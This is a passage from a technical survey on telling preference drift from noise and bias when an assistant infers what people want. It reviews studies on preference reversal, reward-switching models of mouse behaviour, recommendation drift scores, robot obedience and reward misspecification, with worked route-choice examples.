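The form of the question can also trigger a bias. In many experiments, people choose between a safer and a riskier gamble and also say how much each is worth to them. More people tend to choose the safer gamble than to value it more highly. Psychologists have often taken this to mean that people have no stable preferences. An assistant could meet the same problem if it switched from asking which route someone wanted to asking how many extra minutes they would accept for a quieter one.

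*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* examines 323 earlier experiments, 72% of which show this pattern. A standard two-sided test, which assumes that stable preferences make the two shares equal, rejects stable preferences in 67% of the experiments. But differences in noise can also make the shares unequal. If noise is symmetric, preferences are spread symmetrically across people, and the two are independent, stable preferences require only that both shares fall on the same side of 50%. For example, stable preferences are consistent with 60% of people choosing the safer gamble and 80% valuing it more highly, but not with 60% choosing it and 40% valuing it more highly.

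Of the 323 experiments, 45% break this rule, but only 20% do so by more than chance could plausibly explain. If the only assumption is that noise is symmetric, the figure falls to 3%. So stable preferences with noise could explain most of the published disagreements. But a test that allows so many results will miss many real differences, so this isn't strong evidence that preferences are stable.

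The study also uses newer experiments that recorded both choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a more powerful test. The test assumes that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, and checks whether the average preference is the same in both tasks. It rejects stability in 77% of 84 groups of experiments using one estimation method and 82% using another. The differences have no consistent direction, since people seemed more cautious when choosing than when valuing in 54% of groups by the first method and 48% by the second.

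Whether people were more cautious when choosing or when valuing depended partly on the gamble. They tended to be more cautious when choosing if the options were a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes, but more cautious when valuing if the gamble had three. An assistant therefore can't correct for a switch between the two kinds of question by adding a fixed amount.

The high rejection rates depend on assuming normal distributions, but the valuations in these data are not symmetric, so some of the apparent instability may come from that assumption. The study also tests whether preferences stay the same between two kinds of question, not over time. An assistant that switches from one kind of question to the other partway through a record could find a similar difference and wrongly conclude that the person's preferences changed that day.

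### Telling a trigger from the calendar

A fixed bias should return whenever its trigger does, while a lasting change in preference should remain after the trigger is gone. The assistant can therefore restore the old conditions and check whether the old choices return.

| Possible trigger | What the assistant can do | Sign of a fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Ask a day ahead on some evenings and at the last moment on others | The person favours A whenever the app asks ahead, early and late in the record |
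| Framing | Alternate between asking for a choice and asking for a value | The answers differ by question, and the difference stays the same over time |
| Menu | Reorder the list, or add and remove a third route | The choices follow the position or the extra option |

Suppose that after choice 20 the app had switched from asking a day ahead to asking on the evening itself. The assistant could go back to asking a day ahead for 20 evenings, mixed in with others when it asks at the last moment. The hyperbolic discounter described earlier would take A on about 15 of the 20. A person who had come to prefer B regardless of when the app asked, and still took A with probability 0.40, would take it on about 8. If the assistant counted 12 or more choices of A as a return to the old behaviour, it would misclassify the first person about 4% of the time and the second about 6%.

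Delay needs extra care because the wait for a reward on a fixed date gets shorter each day. In the example with 10 and 15, the reversal on day 5 could therefore reflect either hyperbolic discounting or a new impatience. On day 5, the assistant can tell which by also offering a choice between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 11. A hyperbolic discounter will take the immediate 10 but choose the 15 in the later pair, as they did on day 0. Someone who has become less willing to wait an extra day, however far off that day is, will choose the 10 both times.

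Bias and drift are much harder to tell apart when the trigger changes permanently. If a person starts a job with late shifts on the day the app is redesigned, they make every later choice with both the new hours and the new screen. The assistant can restore the old screen for an evening. It can't restore the old job, but it could compare the person's days off with their working days, as long as their preferences don't also depend on whether they are working.

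Preferences can come and go too. Someone may care about quiet on working days and speed at weekends, so a pattern that returns every week could be a bias or a real difference in what they want. Biases can also fade, as when a naive person becomes sophisticated or someone gets used to a new screen. And a bias can cause drift, if someone takes B because it tops the list and gradually grows fond of it. Restoring the old list would then bring back only part of the old behaviour. That part would point to the bias, and any change that remained could be a new preference or a habit that had outlasted its trigger.

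## Fitting drift and switching models to real records

An assistant can't always restore the old conditions or ask the same question twice. If it has only a long record of ordinary behaviour, it has to fit a model in which preferences can change, then judge whether the changes it finds are real. Neuroscientists have built several such models for mice, whose goals they can infer only from behaviour.

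### Giving the drift model a fair rival

A model in which θ can move will almost always fit a record better than one in which nothing can. The assistant can allow for this in four steps:

1. Choose a drift process, meaning a rule for how θ may move.
2. Fit it beside a fixed-preference model that is equally flexible. If θ may change once, for example, the rival can keep the direction of θ fixed and let β change once.
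3. Leave some choices out of the fitting and compare how well the two models predict them.
4. Generate many artificial records from the fixed-preference model, fit the drift model to each, and see how much drift it reports. All of that drift is false.

For the running record, suppose again that any change came after evening 20. The assistant can leave out one choice at a time, fit each model to the other 39 and predict the missing one. For example, if the missing choice is an A from the first half, the reversed-preference model gives it a probability of 14/19.

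| Model, with the change date known | Log-likelihood, all 40 choices used for fitting | Log-likelihood, each choice left out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Constant behaviour | −27.27 | −28.31 |
| Fixed preference for A, β free to change | −25.11 | −26.23 |
| Reversed preference | −24.71 | −26.92 |

The reversed preference fits best but predicts less well than a fixed preference with random choice in the second half. Its predictions for those evenings rely on a probability estimated from 19 choices, and the error in that estimate outweighs the benefit of the better fit. But if the assistant fits both models to the first 30 evenings of the example order used earlier and predicts the last ten, the reversal does better by 0.20. Margins this small mean that the record is too short to decide between the two models.

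The result of the fourth step depends on which fixed-preference model generates the artificial records. The two halves of the real record differ by seven choices of A. If the probability of choosing A is constant at 0.575, a difference at least that large appears in about 4% of artificial records. If the person still prefers A but chooses at random in the second half, it appears in about 31%. An assistant that simulated only constant behaviour would treat the difference as good evidence of drift, even though a tired person with fixed preferences would often produce one as large.

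If the drift model searches the real record for the most likely date of a change, it must also search every artificial record. Otherwise, the simulation will understate how much false drift the search produces.

### Gradual change

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model preferences that move in small steps. They describe the reward with a few maps, each of which gives every location a fixed value. The reward at time t is a weighted sum of the maps:

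r_t(s) = α_{1,t} u_1(s) + … + α_{K,t} u_K(s)

α_{k,t} = α_{k,t−1} + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²

The maps u stay the same and the weights α follow a random walk, so the weights correspond to θ_t. The animal chooses by the Boltzmann formula. Fitting alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed. Estimating a separate reward for every location at every step would take far too many numbers. For a path of 20 steps through a maze with 127 locations, it would take 2,540, while two maps and their weights take 294.

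The data came from an experiment in which mice moved freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. Ten mice were thirsty and had a water port at the end of one corridor. Another ten had been free to drink beforehand and had no port. Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar paths by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others, fitted the model to 80% of each set and tested it on the rest.

For the thirsty mice, the model recovered one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded the entrance, which the mice used as home. The reward for water was higher at first, but the reward for home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, the model recovered a map that rewarded exploring, followed by the same shift towards home. In both groups, the model predicted the held-out paths much better than two standard methods with a fixed reward.

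Those two methods are less flexible than the paper's model, because nothing in them can change over time. A better comparison is the same model with only one map. The map's weight can still rise and fall, but as long as it stays positive, this only makes the same preferences stronger or weaker. Since the model has no separate β, the size of the weight also determines how reliably the animal chooses, so one map with a changing weight amounts to a fixed preference with a changing β. Two maps predicted held-out data better than one for both groups, which is much stronger evidence of a change in goals than the comparison with fixed rewards.

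The method needs more than a hundred paths and assumes that the weights follow the same course in all of them. It suits data from a mouse that repeats a trip to the water port many times, but a person who changes jobs provides only one path, with one change in it. To use this model, an assistant would need records of a change that recurs, such as a shift in someone's priorities between morning and evening on each of a hundred working days.

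Selecting similar paths also excluded roughly the first 25 from each mouse. Ashwood and colleagues welcomed this side effect because they weren't trying to model learning. An assistant that fitted the same model to data starting from a person's first day with a new app would risk mistaking the person's learning for preference drift.

### Switching among a few rewards

A second family of models assumes that the animal has a few fixed rewards and follows one at a time. Researchers usually call these modes or intentions. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, use a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next mode depends only on the current one. Nobody labels the modes in advance, so the fitting procedure has to find them:

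1. Guess a reward for each mode and the probabilities of switching between modes.
2. Calculate how likely the animal was to be in each mode at each step, given everything it did before and afterwards.
3. Re-estimate each reward, giving more weight to the steps at which its mode was likely, and re-estimate the switching probabilities.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

Zhu and colleagues fitted this model to the same two sets of paths through the labyrinth. It predicted held-out paths better than the gradual model, and it also did better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. They conclude that a step function may describe changes of intention better than a smooth curve.

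That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the two models also infer each reward differently. In a simulated grid, the method of Zhu and colleagues predicted better even when both models had only one reward, so some of its advantage there had nothing to do with how rewards change. The simulated agent also switched suddenly by design.

Sudden changes are hard to tell from gradual ones when a model combines many paths. If 20 people switched, one each evening, from taking A with probability 0.75 to taking it with probability 0.40, their average probability of taking A would fall by 1.75 percentage points a night. The gradual model has one set of weights for all the paths, so it would show a smooth decline even though each person switched abruptly.

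Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, take the opposite view to Zhu and colleagues. They argue that behaviour evolves continuously and that cutting it into segments creates artificial boundaries. They add that an animal can do two things at once, such as sniffing while walking, which a single label can't represent. People often have mixed motives too, and their preferences can change without a switch on any particular day, as when someone cares a bit less about quiet each month.

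### When the model leaves out the recent past

The water port in the labyrinth gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that had just drunk there had a good reason to leave, even if it wanted water as much as ever. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, add this kind of history to a switching model in two places. The chance of changing mode can depend on the animal's location, and the reward in each mode can depend on its previous location as well as its current one:

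probability of the next mode = P(z_{t+1} | z_t, s_t)

reward in mode z = r_z(s_t, s_{t−1})

Here z_t is the mode at time t. Choices within a mode follow a Boltzmann formula with a preset β.

They first tested the model on 200 simulated paths through a small grid, in which the agent received water only once per visit. They compared the full model with a model that had a single fixed reward and with three switching models that left out one or both kinds of history. Only the full model recovered the true rewards accurately.

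For the real labyrinth, they divided the records of the ten thirsty mice into 238 sequences of 500 steps. These are a harder test than the short, similar paths in the earlier studies. They fitted the models to 80% of the sequences, and both kinds of history improved prediction on the rest. With the full model, they found three modes: seeking water, going home and exploring. In the exploring mode, a mouse already at the port valued leaving at 1.0 and staying at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

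The three simpler switching models produced many rapid switches that the full model did not. They also labelled as "seeking water" some periods in which the mouse never visited the port. So a model that leaves out relevant history can show changes of goal that disappear when the history is included. Similarly, an assistant that has no record of a holiday can mistake unusual behaviour the evening before it for a change of preference.

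Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering around an empty arena, using 159 sequences of behaviours such as walking, sniffing and grooming. In this dataset, letting the reward depend on the previous behaviour made held-out predictions worse. They suspect this happened because they had merged repeated behaviours, which left uneven gaps in time between steps. Even so, the result shows that a held-out test can reject a more complicated model.

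Even when β is set in advance, a switch between modes may reflect only a change in noise, because the two modes' rewards can differ only in scale. An assistant should therefore check whether the trade-offs between features also changed.

### Learning when the switches happen

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the Markov chain with a small neural network that carries a running summary of the past. This lets the chance of switching depend on something that builds up, such as tiredness, without the researcher deciding how far back to look. At each step, the network gives a weight f_k to each of K rewards. The model then combines these weights with how well each reward explains the action:

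probability of reward k ∝ f_k × π_k(a | s)

Here π_k is the Boltzmann policy for reward k. In a simulation, an agent became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The model's estimated probability of giving up rose with the hidden count of collisions.

Sheng and colleagues then used the 238 labyrinth sequences, testing on each fifth of the data in turn. With three rewards, the average held-out log-likelihood per move was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the full model of Ke and colleagues. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the mouse's actual move was 0.52 instead of 0.48. The score depended heavily on the number of rewards:

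| Number of rewards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood per move | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

Sheng and colleagues settle on three goals, partly because they see the held-out prediction scores levelling off from four onwards and partly because the mice had two obvious goals plus exploration. But the scores were still rising at six, so held-out prediction alone is not enough to determine how many goals the mice had.

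The held-out scores for the labyrinth may also be too high. The network's input at each step includes the move the mouse makes at that step. If the score uses the resulting weights, the prediction is partly based on the move being predicted.

For example, suppose a person tosses a coin each evening to choose between routes A and B, and a model has two rewards, one giving A a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. A network that receives tonight's choice as input can put all its weight on the reward that favours that choice. The log-likelihood per choice is then −0.11, although no prediction made before the toss can average better than −0.69. The inferred preference would also change on half of all evenings.

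Nothing in the paper shows that the labyrinth scores suffer much from this. Sheng and colleagues mention a preliminary version that predicts the next reward from earlier observations alone. It scored about as well, though its reward maps were harder to interpret. An assistant would need that kind of version anyway, because it has to predict tonight's choice before the person makes it.

The estimated duration of each mode also depends partly on an assumption. For the labyrinth, the researchers penalised the network for changing its weights quickly, so the steadiness of the recovered goals partly reflects that penalty as well as the mice's behaviour.

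They also applied the model to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. With four rewards, it separated approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. These rewards are useful descriptions, but each one corresponds to a stage of one plan, since an operator moving a cup presumably wanted the cup moved throughout. Similarly, an assistant that found separate rewards for walking to the station and boarding the train shouldn't conclude that the person's preference for walking had changed.

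### Lapses that turn out to last

Models of choice often treat occasional errors as lapses that occur independently on each trial. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that mice instead alternate between distinct strategies when making perceptual decisions. They found a similar pattern in their analysis of nine mice choosing between two water spouts. Only one spout gave water at a time, and the experimenters switched which one did once a mouse was choosing correctly at least 75% of the time.

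Overall, the mice chose correctly on 74% of trials. A model with one strategy and independent lapses would spread the errors evenly. The switching model found three strategies:

- In the first, the mouse repeated a choice that had produced water and switched after one that hadn't. It was correct 86% of the time.
- In the second, it still tended to repeat successful choices, but after an error it chose at random.
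- In the third, it usually switched spouts whatever had just happened.

Accuracy was only 64% and 56% with the other two strategies. The first two of the three strategies could last many trials, while the third usually lasted only a few.

The clustering of errors can be subtle. Suppose a mouse spends 54% of its time in a state with 86% accuracy and the rest in one with 60% accuracy, and rarely changes state. It will be correct 74% of the time overall. The chance of an error straight after another error will be about 32%, compared with 26% if errors are independent. This difference would be undetectable in 40 choices but obvious in thousands.

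The mice presumably wanted water under all three strategies, so these lapses need not reflect changes in preference, even though they were not independent noise. The method gives each strategy a separate reward because it has no other way to explain a lasting difference in behaviour. A mouse that has stopped paying attention has a different planner but may have the same θ.

The third strategy also appeared mainly just after the spouts swapped, when the old choice stopped working, so it looks like a response to the change. Zhu and colleagues interpret it as deliberate exploration and found more of it when the mouse had been performing well before the swap.

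### Drift scores in recommendation

Companies have far longer records of people than neuroscientists have of mice, but a drift score can mislead no matter how many people it covers. In *MEMOIR*, Bae (2026) studied Amazon reviews by 99,355 people who had each reviewed at least five items of electronics, clothing, shoes or jewellery. Bae measured how much each person's mix of product categories changed from one active month to the next.

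The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two months have the same mix and 1 when they have no category in common:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are the shares of each category in the two months, and H is entropy in bits, which measures how spread out the shares are. The average was 0.795. Bae takes this as evidence that preferences change for nearly everyone.

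But fixed preferences can give the same figure. Suppose a person always likes five categories equally and reviews one item a month, chosen at random. The divergence between two months is 0 if both reviews fall in the same category, which happens one time in five, and 1 otherwise, so the average is 0.80.

| Items reviewed per month | Average divergence with fixed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
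| 2 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.08 |

People in the data had reviews in 5.7 months on average, and some had only five reviews in total, so many of these months probably contained just one or two reviews. The score may mostly reflect how little people reviewed.

Bae's other two measures have the same weakness. One is the share of items that are new to the person, which was 100% for the typical user. People rarely buy the same headphones twice, so we would expect this even if their taste in headphones never changed. The other is how much a person's average rating varies between months, which is also above zero whenever ratings are noisy.

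Bae compares drift scores between people but doesn't report what they would be if nobody's preferences had changed. One could estimate this by shuffling each person's reviews among their active months, keeping the number in each month the same, and recalculating the scores. If the average were still 0.79, almost none of the original figure would be drift. If it fell to 0.60, the order of the reviews would clearly matter, but drift, seasonal shopping or buying several related items at once could each explain the fall.

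A score based on adjacent periods can also miss a lasting change. In the example order of the running record, the person takes A on 7, 8, 4 and 4 evenings in successive blocks of ten. Adjacent blocks differ by 17 percentage points on average, but someone with a constant 0.575 probability of taking A would also average about 17 points. The score hides the large drop between the second and third blocks by averaging it with the smaller differences on either side.

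The recommendations in Bae's study are a more direct test, because a model of drift should help predict what people choose next. MEMOIR uses a language model to summarise each month, then combines a person's current tastes, their direction of change and a prediction of their future tastes. Its main accuracy score, which rewards placing the right item near the top of a list, was 0.0643. The strongest competing method, which doesn't model drift explicitly, scored 0.0641.

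Removing the parts of MEMOIR's training that encourage smooth changes lowered the score by 0.0001. Removing the division into months lowered it by 0.0010, and replacing the descriptions of items with random starting values raised the score slightly. Bae concludes that no single component explains the system's performance.

Bae instead emphasises how MEMOIR's performance against the same rival varied with people's drift scores. MEMOIR scored 0.0041 higher for the quarter of people with the highest drift scores and 0.0011 higher for the quarter with the lowest, but 0.0032 lower for everyone in between. If the drift scores measured drift and MEMOIR made good use of it, its advantage should increase steadily with the drift score. Bae suggests that people in the middle may have tastes that go back and forth, but hasn't tested this.

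### Testing assistants on changed preferences

A language-model assistant may have to work out from old conversations whether a user has changed their mind. Testing this ability requires both users who changed their minds and users who didn't.

Suppose a user says four times that they prefer A, then once that they prefer B. If they have changed their mind, an assistant that follows the latest statement will be right, and one that follows the majority will be wrong. For a user whose preference is fixed but whose statements each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the latest statement is right 90% of the time, while the majority of five statements is right 99% of the time. If a test included only one kind of user, a fixed rule would therefore score well, and the best rule would depend on which kind of user the designers had chosen.

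A better test would include both kinds of user and report the results for each separately. The histories would also need to contain something that distinguishes the two, such as a reason for the change or a later statement, because when the words are identical and both kinds of user are equally likely to have said them, no assistant can do better than chance at telling them apart.

The assistant's most useful response might be to ask one more question. If a user whose preference has changed repeats B 90% of the time, and one who misspoke returns to A 90% of the time, the answer would identify nine out of ten users correctly. A test that gives credit only for an immediate answer would discourage the assistant from asking.

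### Warning signs in a fitted model

If the date of a fitted switch moves when β is allowed to change, the original date may be wrong. Suppose a person's log-odds of taking A are 2 for 20 evenings, fall to 0.5 for the next ten because they are tired, and fall to −0.5 for the last ten because they have come to prefer B. A model with β fixed and one change in reward fits best with that change after evening 20, when the person had only become tired. A model that also allows one change in β can place the tiredness after evening 20 and the new preference after evening 30. An assistant should run both versions before relying on the date of a switch.

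Another is a hidden state that keeps coinciding with something observable, such as the time of day, a new screen or a bad journey the evening before. The assistant can add that information to the fixed-preference model. If the hidden state then no longer improves predictions, the behaviour can be explained without a lasting change in preference.

The assistant should also be suspicious of a gain that vanishes on held-out data, but the result depends on which data it holds out. If it leaves out single evenings, a switching model can infer the missing mode from the evenings on either side. That is reasonable for studying the past, but it makes the model look better at forecasting than it is. To test whether the model can predict what a person will want, the assistant has to fit it only to earlier choices and test it on later ones. Even a model of a real change may fail this test if the next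 change comes without warning.

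## How each mistake distorts what the assistant does

The assistant has to suggest a route tonight even if it can't tell from any fitted model whether the person's preferences have changed. If it mistakes noise for drift, it follows a few accidental choices. If it makes the opposite mistake, it treats the person's new choices as slips and overrules them.

### How far back to look

Suppose a person picks the route they prefer 70% of the time, and each evening the assistant suggests whichever route they took more often recently. Counting only a few choices makes the assistant more likely to switch its suggestion because of chance variation, while counting many makes it slower to switch when the person's preference changes.

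| | Last 5 choices | Last 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions while the preference is stable | 16% | 2% |
| How often the suggestion changes while the preference is stable | Every 9 choices | Every 120 choices |
| New choices needed after a true reversal | About 3 | About 13 |

The last row follows from the majority rule. The person is as reliable after the reversal as before, so on average the majority favours the new preference once more than half of the remembered choices were made after the reversal.

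Which memory is better depends on how often preferences reverse. Suppose they reverse once every N choices. As a rough approximation, treat the suggestion as always wrong until the majority tips, and as wrong at the usual rate from then on:

wrong suggestions with the last 5 = 3 + 0.163 (N − 3)

wrong suggestions with the last 25 = 13 + 0.017 (N − 13)

The long and short memories make equally many mistakes when N is about 70. If reversals are rarer than that, the long memory makes fewer mistakes, and if they are more common, the short one does. The majority actually tips gradually, but using the exact chance of a wrong suggestion each evening only moves the break-even point to 72. The calculation also assumes that reversals are at least 25 choices apart and that all wrong suggestions are equally harmful.

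The break-even point is very sensitive to noise. For someone who picks their preferred route 90% of the time, the short memory is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the long one is worth having only if reversals are rarer than about one in 1,200 choices. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation* (Piray and Daw, 2021) describes the same trade-off for learning in general. How fast someone should learn depends on volatility (the speed of change) relative to moment-to-moment noise, and the estimate of each depends on the estimate of the other.

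*Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* (2025) points out that volatility makes consecutive observations more alike, while noise makes them less alike. People don't always manage to use this difference. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025), participants learned faster when volatility was high, but noise had no overall effect on their learning rate. When volatility was low, more noise made them learn faster, although it should have made them learn more slowly.

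In the example order of the running record, the assistant that remembers 5 choices starts suggesting B after evening 25 and never switches back. The one that remembers 25 choices first suggests B after evening 38 and is still switching between suggestions when the record ends. If the person came to prefer B after evening 20, the long memory delayed the right suggestion by almost two weeks compared with the short one. If they were only tired, the short memory has produced wrong suggestions since evening 25.

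An assistant that assumes a single fixed θ gives old choices as much weight as new ones. If someone prefers A for 200 evenings and then switches to B, it takes about another 200 evenings before they have chosen B as often as A. By then the record is split almost evenly, as it would be if the person chose at random. The assistant may therefore lower its estimate of β and give even less weight to what the person does next.

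### Deciding at 60 to 40

The assistant can weigh the explanations by how probable they are instead of following a fixed memory rule. In the running record, the log-likelihood gap of 0.40 means that the observed choices are about 1.5 times as likely under a reversed preference as under a fixed preference for A with random choice in the second half. If the assistant considered only these two explanations and thought them equally likely beforehand, it should now give a reversal a probability of about 60%.

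These odds are only illustrative, because they come from best-fitting values and assume that the assistant knows the date of any change. When the date was unknown, the gap was 0.04, which gives odds of 51 to 49. An assistant that initially thought random choice three times as likely as a reversal would put the probability of a reversal at 33%, even if it knew the date.

Let p be the probability of a reversal. If the assistant stays with A and the person now prefers B, the person loses L_stay. If it switches to B and the person still prefers A, they lose L_switch. Switching is worthwhile when

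p × L_stay > (1 − p) × L_switch

p > L_switch / (L_switch + L_stay)

If the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the person no longer prefers A, it should switch when wrongly switching and wrongly staying cause equal losses, because the threshold is then 50%. It should keep suggesting A if wrongly switching causes more than 1.5 times the loss of wrongly staying.

As in the earlier worst-case comparison, the loss estimated from the record is roughly 1.10 an evening for wrongly switching to B and 0.41 for wrongly staying with A. The assistant should therefore switch only if the probability that the person now prefers B is above 1.10 / 1.51, or 0.73. The expected loss is 0.25 an evening from suggesting A and 0.44 from suggesting B, so the assistant should stay with A even though the person probably prefers B by now.

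That conclusion could easily change, because the assistant should switch if the person now prefers B by more than 0.73, and an estimate of 0.41 based on 20 choices has a standard error of about 0.46. The losses should also reflect how long each mistake would last. A person can quickly correct a false alarm if the assistant listens to them, but an assistant that treats their new choices as slips could miss a real change for months.

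### Obeying or overruling

The assistant could also do whatever the person asks each evening. Under the two explanations above, the expected loss would be 0.32 an evening, slightly worse than always suggesting A. But this figure counts every request that goes against the person's usual preference as a mistake. If they sometimes ask for B for reasons the assistant can't see, obeying those requests causes no loss.

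*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when a robot should overrule a person. At each step, the person orders an action. The robot learns about θ from the orders, and either carries out the action or does something else. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it can expect to get for the person compared with always obeying.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that with a correct model of the person, the best possible robot never has a negative autonomy advantage. It does as well as an obedient robot if the person never makes mistakes, and better otherwise. The less reliable the person is, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, but it takes longer to appear because noisy orders are less informative.

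These results assume that θ never changes. If it does change, the best policy depends on how often. Obeying the person who picks their preferred route 70% of the time gives them the wrong route 30% of the time, however often their preference reverses. An assistant that follows the majority of their previous 25 requests is wrong only 2% of the time while the preference is stable, but it is usually wrong for about 13 evenings after each reversal. Obedience gives fewer wrong routes than following the majority of either the last 5 or the last 25 requests if the preference reverses more often than about once every 15 choices. Following the last 5 is best if it reverses about once every 15 to 72 choices, and following the last 25 is best if reversals are rarer.

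A wrong model can make overruling harmful even without drift. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model and towards obedience. In the assistive bandit simulations described earlier, assistants with the wrong model often left people worse off than no assistance, which also supports caution.

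Getting β wrong is harmless here too, provided the robot acts on whichever θ makes the orders most probable. The error can do harm if the robot combines the orders with prior beliefs. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that A is better than B by 1, the only other possibility is that B is better by 1, and the person asks for B. If β is 3, the request is 20 times as likely if B is better than if A is, and the assistant narrowly decides to obey. If β is 1, the request is only 2.7 times as likely, so the assistant is still 87% sure about A and overrules the person. An assistant that lowers β because it mistakes drift for noise therefore also becomes harder to correct.

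Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulations. For each one, it checks whether an estimate of θ based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. With the right features, the two actions should nearly always match, so if they often differ, the robot should keep obeying.

However, the test wouldn't detect drift, because it checks each order separately, and the orders of someone whose preferences have changed still make sense one at a time. To notice the change, the assistant would have to compare estimates from different periods.

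### How much a small modelling error matters

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a discouraging and an encouraging answer. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two give every action the same probability. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

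The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, such as how hard someone presses a pedal. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any positive limit on the model's error, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit but the assistant's estimate of θ has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

Hong and colleagues construct such a person by starting from the assumed model and changing it only at the observed actions. In one example, θ lies between 0 and 1, higher values make higher actions more rewarding, and the assistant sees a single action. The person behaves exactly as the model predicts unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they are enormously more likely to choose an action within a tiny interval around the observed one. If the observed action is close to 1, an assistant using the model infers a high θ, even though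 a θ near zero is the best explanation.

Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the actions the assistant happens to record. The encouraging result rules such quirks out by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of θ. Roughly, this means that if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues then prove that

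expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply curved the log-probability is. The average covers the situations the person actually encounters. The bound is tightest when each choice says a lot about θ.

Suppose a person prefers A to B by 1, but B is at the top of the list, which biases their choices towards it by 0.5. If the model leaves out this bias, the assistant infers a preference gap of only 0.5, even with unlimited data. The divergence is 0.028 and the squared error is 0.25. Halving the bias reduces both to about a quarter of these values.

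Their experiments are consistent with this. In three simulated grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, they gave simulated people false beliefs about how their actions worked. They also made the people in the grids short-sighted, and simulated people who were still learning to play the landing game. Larger departures from the assumed model came with larger errors in the inferred reward, but there was no sign that a tiny departure could cause a huge error.

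The researchers then collected landings from ten real people, who tended to crash before reaching a pad off to one side because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to this behaviour, the estimate of where people wanted to land steadily improved. The evidence is limited because the researchers fitted one policy to all ten people and θ is a single number.

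Hong and colleagues also assume that the true θ is identifiable, whereas the earlier worst-case results for a slightly wrong discount rate came from settings where many rewards fit the same behaviour. Some modelling errors are large, as Chan and colleagues found when their simulated observer treated bias as noise.

The guarantee also doesn't cover drift, because the theorem compares the estimate with a single true θ. Suppose a person takes A with probability 0.7 for 200 evenings and with probability 0.3 for the next ten. Over the whole record, a model with a fixed θ has an average divergence of 0.015, about half that of the model that ignored the list bias. But with β at 1, it infers that the person prefers A by 0.76 when they now prefer B by 0.85. Its squared error for the current preference is 2.6, ten times as large as for the model that ignored the list bias. An assistant that judges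 its model by average fit will therefore overlook a recent reversal, the change that matters most for tonight's suggestion.

### Robots that ignore learning

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when a robot assumes that a person can't change. In its simulations, a person steered a robot arm, which carried out the average of the person's command and the robot's own. In one task, the person wanted to put an object in one of three trays but didn't notice that only one had room. In another, they wanted to move straight towards a cup, although a grasp from above was more likely to succeed.

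A robot that treated the person's goal as fixed didn't push hard enough to change their mind. The two kept working against each other until the robot gave up and followed the person's commands. A robot that modelled how the person learned made more effort at the start, then needed to help less, and the task went better overall.

The researchers assumed that the robot knew which tray or movement was best. That is reasonable in these tasks, since the person presumably wanted a tray with room all along and only their immediate goal changed. An assistant suggesting routes home doesn't know which route the person would want, and if it guesses wrong, pushing harder at the start will only make the mistake worse.

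Tian and colleagues also tested ten people on a real robot arm that drifted to one side. When the robot exaggerated the drift to teach people about it, their commands came closer to the best possible ones than when they practised alone. But they didn't feel they had performed better or understood the robot better. An assistant that relied on people to notice its influence might therefore get no complaints, even while changing their behaviour.

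The robot used a fairly flexible neural network to learn how people change. Tian and colleagues warn that if people have a bias that the rest of the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the network will compensate by learning a false account of how people change. The robot could then influence them in unintended ways.

### When the assistant causes the change

When an assistant's suggestions can change what someone wants, its diagnosis of their behaviour also affects what it tries to achieve. In the dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues, the AI system's actions help determine the person's next reward function. Informally, a person's reward function at a given time is whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would output if applied to how they evaluate outcomes at that moment.

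This definition makes the model usable without a theory of true preferences, but it also builds in the method's mistakes. If the method can't tell cravings, false beliefs or biases from preferences, they become part of the reward, and the reward changes when they pass. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in beliefs or appetite generally shouldn't count as changes in reward, but they doubt that any method will separate everything out, so they let the method in use set the boundary.

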